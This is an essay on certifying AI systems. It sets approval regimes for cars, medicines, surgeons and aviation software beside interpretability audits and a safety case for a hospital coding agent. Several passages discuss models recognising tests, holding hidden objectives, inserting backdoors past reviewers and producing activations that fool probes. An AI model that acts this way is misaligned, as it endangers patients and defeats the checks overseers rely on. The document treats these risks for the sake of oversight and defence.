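Regulators approve cars, medicines and surgeons without a mathematical proof that any of them is safe. Researchers disagree about why this works, and so about whether it could work for AI. Some think a test predicts later performance only if a causal theory connects the two, in which case certification would require some understanding of how a model works. Others think approval depends on institutions that limit how people use a product, monitor the results and can withdraw permission, whether or not anyone understands the product.

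### Why a crash test predicts a crash

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that certification needs a causal theory, and its first example is car safety. American regulators mostly test crashes at 35 miles (56 km) per hour. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and a slower crash involves less deceleration. A car that protects its passengers at 56 km/h should therefore also protect them at 40, so one test covers many untested crashes. In a drug trial, researchers can use pharmacology to judge which differences between patients matter. If the right dose depends on body weight, results from 80 kg patients apply to later patients of about 80 kg. The theory can be incomplete, but it has to be good enough for the regulator to work out which cases to test.

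Deep learning has no such theory, they argue, because nobody knows which features of an input a network responds to. Their example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. In a small benchmark, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe request does. A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing "help" would get full marks but would still answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". A larger benchmark might contain similar but subtler coincidences.

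Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave later. If testers draw tasks at random from the hospital's real work, the rule of three bounds the failure rate on that work without any theory of the model. They reply that developers keep changing models until they pass, which fits the models to the accidents of the test. That is a real problem with reused benchmarks, but testers can avoid it by drawing new tasks after the developer has fixed the weights. The argument is much stronger for conditions that the sample leaves out. We have no equivalent of Newton's laws from which to infer that an agent that is safe on routine changes is also safe during a system outage, and an explanation of how the agent works would help most there.

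Despite this argument, the paper proposes rules that depend only on how a system is used and don't require regulators to inspect models, because it considers interpretability far from able to provide guarantees. In dangerous uses, such as medical devices and border control, a person would have to oversee the system's decisions and take responsibility for them, however well the model scored. In low-risk uses, such as games and spam filters, a warning label like those on cigarettes would describe how the system may fail. The hospital's approval step formally satisfies the rule for dangerous uses. But the paper warns that an overseer can become a "rubber stamp", and an engineer who approves 200 changes a week could easily become one.

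### Why nobody inspects a surgeon's brain

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, point out that societies license surgeons without a theory of how they think, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to take the licence away. They call it a fallacy to make understanding a model's internals the deciding condition for using it. People can do without that understanding when they can check the outputs independently. Even a fully understood model could still be used for the wrong job, with nobody responsible for it.

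They want approval to cover a specific use, because a model's abilities are uneven. In one field experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. The hospital's agent might convert message formats perfectly but make mistakes with infusion rates.

Under their scheme, a use needs a defined scope, an independent way to check outputs, monitoring after release, a named party who answers for harm, a way for affected people to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each of these six scores 1 if it is present and documented and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest score:

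VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆).

If the hospital had everything except a procedure for withdrawing the agent, its average score would be 5/6, or 83%, but its minimum would be 0, so it could not use the agent. Existing institutions often fall short of this standard. One review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the documents for only 62 of them, or 9%, included a forward-looking study of performance after release.

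Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, but argue that understanding a fault does not fix it. They cite a clinical study in which a model's activations revealed hazards more reliably than its outputs did, with a gap of 53 percentage points. This objection matters less to a certifier than to a developer, since a certifier can refuse a certificate without knowing how to repair the fault.

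The comparison with surgeons has limits. Surgeons fear losing their licences, but Stanovsky and colleagues note that punishment cannot reform an AI system. Patients can still sue the hospital or the developer, however. A surgeon also treats one patient at a time, while thousands of hospitals could use the same model and have the same defect at once.

Konrad and colleagues would not approve autonomous use where nobody has a plausible way to check the outputs. By the same logic, they could not approve a use that is safe only if the agent has no hidden objective, because nobody can reliably check that yet. They could still approve a use that would be safe even if the agent had one.

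### Medicines and aircraft

The history of medicine mostly supports the institutional view. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it reduces inflammation until 1971. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still debate how it works.

Stanovsky and colleagues cite thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, as a warning about approval without proper scientific measurement. The FDA responded by demanding stricter trials and proof of effectiveness, but not an explanation of how each drug works. In 1998, it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it from pregnant patients. Researchers did not identify a protein through which the drug causes birth defects until 2010.

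Stanovsky and colleagues could fairly answer that they ask only for the best theory available, and that biology gives some reason to expect similar patients to respond similarly. Drug trials also have an advantage over tests of language models. Where possible, researchers conceal who receives the drug and who receives a placebo, because knowing this can change how patients feel and how doctors judge them. A language model may be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use, which a drug cannot do.

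Certification of aviation software comes closer to requiring understanding. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the speed is low and the flaps are up. The testers need one case in which both conditions are true, one in which only the speed is low, and one in which only the flaps are up. The standard relies on programmers having written each piece of code for a known reason, and it doesn't require a measured failure rate.

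This approach fails for a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a test on a single input can run nearly all of it and still show almost nothing about what the weights do. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts on certification and explainable AI. One expert said that certifying ordinary software assumes that a test on one input also covers similar inputs, and that a competent programmer does not make completely unpredictable errors. With a network, it is hard to say which inputs are similar, and nobody programmed the decisions.

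The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to fill this gap with "learning assurance", which it describes in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The developer defines the conditions in which a system will operate, shows that the data represent those conditions and tests how well the model generalises within them. EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them, such as pilots and accident investigators, but not for a full account of the network's mechanism. This approach suits a system that finds a runway in a camera image, because engineers can list the relevant kinds of weather, light and runway. A language model accepts any text, so the hospital would have to define the agent's conditions by restricting its programs, tools and types of request.

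Most of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed expected explanation methods to be at most a helpful addition to certification, though several had found errors with them during development. This view may not apply to probes or causal interventions, because the interviews took place in early 2024, when the methods in common use mainly showed which parts of an input mattered.

### What carries over to a model that recognises tests

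Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best precedent for a product that recognises a test. In 2015, American regulators announced that the company had programmed the cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions during real driving, without reading the software. Testing in real use can therefore defeat test recognition, provided that people can measure the harm, but the hospital has no instrument for detecting backdoors.

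| What makes approval work elsewhere | Does it hold for the hospital's agent? |
|---|---|
| The product stays the same after approval | Yes, if the hospital fixes the weights, instructions and tools |
| Tests resemble later use | Mostly for routine changes, much less for emergencies |
| The product cannot recognise a test | No |
| Engineers can trace each behaviour to a requirement | Not for the agent, but often for the code it writes |
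| Failures become visible | Often for wrong doses, often not for backdoors |
| Somebody can withdraw the product | Yes, if the hospital can also undo the agent's changes |

Internal evidence would add most where the agent might recognise that it is being tested or cause harm that nobody notices. For dosing errors in routine work, the hospital can rely on sampling and monitoring, as medicine does.

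### Proposals for using internal evidence

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that an audit of a model's mechanisms must meet eight requirements, which together describe a sequence of work. First, experts in the field where the model will be used define safe behaviour. Technical auditors then find and validate the circuits responsible for it, translate the explanation into the field's terms, and estimate how much of the behaviour it covers. If somebody corrects the model, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

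According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating those circuits faithfully while measuring how much of the model's behaviour the translation covers. A certificate would depend heavily on both. At the hospital, a pharmacist could define a dangerous change to the dosing program, but could not judge the auditors' explanation without knowing whether it covered 30% or 95% of the agent's behaviour.

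*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) gives an example of why translation is difficult. A medical model advises a 72-year-old against surgery, and auditors find a component that responds to the patient's age. The component might detect age itself or overall surgical risk. The auditors can find out which by testing the model on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. If they wrongly assume it detects age and remove it to correct an age bias, they remove a legitimate assessment of risk.

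The paper is a research plan for a system that would run such experiments automatically and let a doctor correct the model in plain language. The system would judge an explanation by whether it helps the doctor catch mistakes, which is a better standard than whether the doctor finds it convincing. But the plan for checking corrections looks circular. To stop a model from using hair colour, the system would retrain it until an "investigator" model that reads its activations detects no influence from hair colour, then use the same investigator to test whether the correction had worked. The model might only have learned to represent hair colour in a way that the investigator can't read. A better check would be to change the hair colour in the patients' records and see whether the model's advice changes.

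Seth and Sankarapu propose a narrower pilot that could start with existing tools. The developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", for example that it refuses requests for detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that recognises such requests from the model's activations, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on unseen cases;
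- a causal intervention in which disabling particular components lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during that training.

An independent verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret. The verifier has a fixed budget, such as one day on one AI chip, and publishes the result even if the evidence does not hold up. The verifier or another independent body sets the minimum thresholds, so the developer cannot negotiate them down.

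The pilot would give outsiders internal evidence that they could reproduce, which they rarely have now, but its thresholds are less impressive. If the refusal rate averages 98% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the intervention only has to lower it to 95%. A drop that small would show that the components contribute to refusals but leave most refusals unexplained. The probe's threshold draws on early results for deception probes, which later work found much less reliable on other kinds of lies. A correct explanation might also fail the before-and-after comparison, because safety training could connect a new response to a concept of danger that the model already had.

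A bigger limitation is that the verifier must be able to tell from a set of test cases whether the claim is true. This seems to exclude the claim that a model has no hidden objective, which Seth and Sankarapu think most needs internal evidence. They also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce activations that satisfy the probe. Secure environments can already handle probes on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but full interventions on models with more than 405 billion are not yet practical.

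They say they would substantially revise their position if pilots over two or three years showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at detecting sophisticated misalignment. They would want governments to ask developers for narrower claims if the evidence could not be made reproducible.

A result that a verifier can reproduce may still be wrong. Two of the experts in the study by Fresz and colleagues said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. This is risky when an explanation can be false without anyone intending to mislead. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims that a small circuit performs a task, and a tool that uses a language model to look for the required evidence in a written explanation. The tool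 could detect that researchers had skipped a check, but not that they had done it badly, because it processes only their account, so a verifier would still have to repeat the experiment.

Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that it was too early for governments to require inspection, but that companies should have to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, also says such disclosure could help, but that it would probably not be enough to rank companies' efforts. It recommends that federal agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy AI, which would require a ranking that does not yet exist.

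A disclosure rule seems a better policy for now than a mandate, although it would suit Anthropic, which has a large interpretability team and already publishes many of its findings. A company could satisfy a premature mandate with a long list of readable features, which researchers can extract even from a network with random weights. Disclosure would help a certifier only if companies reported how often their methods missed planted defects, as well as the cases in which inspection succeeded.

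### A safety case for the hospital's agent

The hospital can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case. Its main claim might be that, for the next year, the agent can prepare changes on a copy of the medication and laboratory software without unacceptable risk to patients. One interviewed expert suggested judging AI by whether it is likely to reduce injuries overall. The board could apply this by comparing the agent's errors with those of the hospital's programmers. The table breaks the main claim into parts.

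| Claim | Main evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do the work | It passes the hospital's checks, and an engineer confirms that it did not alter them | Tests |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its changes contain a dose-altering error | About 3,000 new tasks based on past requests, with no such error, then a count of errors in real use | Tests and monitoring |
| Its code is equally good whether or not it expects a review | Pairs of tasks, activation swaps between them, and the same inspection of copies with a planted defect | Tests and inspection |
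| It cannot change live software by itself or send data outside the hospital | Access controls, with proofs about the code that enforces them where possible | Ordinary engineering |
| The hospital will notice harmful changes and can undo them | Trials of the reviewers, a log the agent cannot edit, and practice at restoring old versions | Monitoring |

The safety case relies mostly on access controls and review. Its argument is that these make serious harm unlikely even if the model is able to attack the patient-records system and has a hidden objective that motivates it to do so. It includes no claim that the model lacks either. Seth and Sankarapu point out that controls limit the risk for as long as they work, whereas internal evidence limits it only if the model really has the property in question.

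Inspection still affects how closely the hospital should review the agent's changes. Without it, the claim about equally good code would rest on pairs of tasks that the agent might recognise as a test, so the hospital should review every change in full. A sensitive inspection that found no problems would justify a lighter review of routine changes.

The hospital can also measure how often its reviewers catch backdoors. Suppose it secretly adds backdoors to 50 changes on the copy, removes them before anything goes live, and finds that the reviewers caught 45. Their true detection rate is then probably above 80%. If the agent later attempts ten backdoors and the reviewers have an 80% chance of catching each one, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, but the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%.

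Review would therefore almost certainly expose an agent that kept trying to insert backdoors, but probably only after one had reached the live software. Once reviewers find one backdoor, the hospital has to stop the agent and recheck all its changes. The calculation also depends on the agent's backdoors being no subtler than the planted ones, and an expert programmer may be able to write subtler ones.

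The rest of Konrad and colleagues' scheme is mostly administrative. The hospital is accountable for its use of the agent, an independent body signs the certificate, and a nurse or patient who suspects a software error can demand an investigation.

### When the certificate lapses

The certificate lapses if the weights, instructions, tools or use change, but some of the evidence may still be valid.

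| What changes | What may still be valid | What the certifier has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Evidence about access controls | Tests and inspection of the agent, and trials of the reviewers if its code looks different |
| The instructions or tools | Records of how the developer trained the model | Tests with the new arrangement, and inspection on the new inputs |
| The use, such as direct access to the live patient database | Some results about the agent's coding ability | The whole safety case, because it assumed that the agent worked on a copy |
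| Nothing at this hospital, but the same model fails elsewhere | Possibly everything, depending on the cause | Suspend the certificate until somebody knows whether the failure could happen here |

Even a small update to the weights could accidentally introduce a defect, since red teams can plant defects with brief training. The update may also make a probe trained on the old activations inaccurate. Giving the agent a new tool changes its inputs and therefore its activations, so an earlier clean inspection may no longer apply.

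This conflicts with the system that Barez proposes, in which every correction by a doctor permanently changes the model and would therefore invalidate the hospital's certificate. A hospital could instead collect corrections for several months and submit them together as a new version, while keeping the approved version in service. Under American medical-device law, the FDA can already approve a plan in advance that lists the changes a manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. A similar plan could work for a routine update to the agent, but hardly for replacing it with a new model.

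For renewal, the certifier also needs test tasks and planted defects that the new version cannot have seen, because the developer may have trained it on text that includes the old tasks or a published inspection report.

Suspension works best if the hospital decides beforehand when to suspend the agent. Konrad and colleagues ask for documented thresholds, a named person who makes the decision and a record of how quickly that person acts. One confirmed backdoor should be enough to suspend the agent. For dose-altering errors, the hospital can calculate a threshold. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, four or more errors in 1,000 changes would happen only about 2% of the time, so a fourth error would be a strong reason for suspension.

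The certifier should keep a list of every organisation that uses the same weights, so that a backdoor found at one hospital leads to checks at all of them. Each hospital also needs engineers, or an older approved version, to take over the work during a suspension. Otherwise its managers will be tempted to ignore the threshold while the laboratory waits for a repair.
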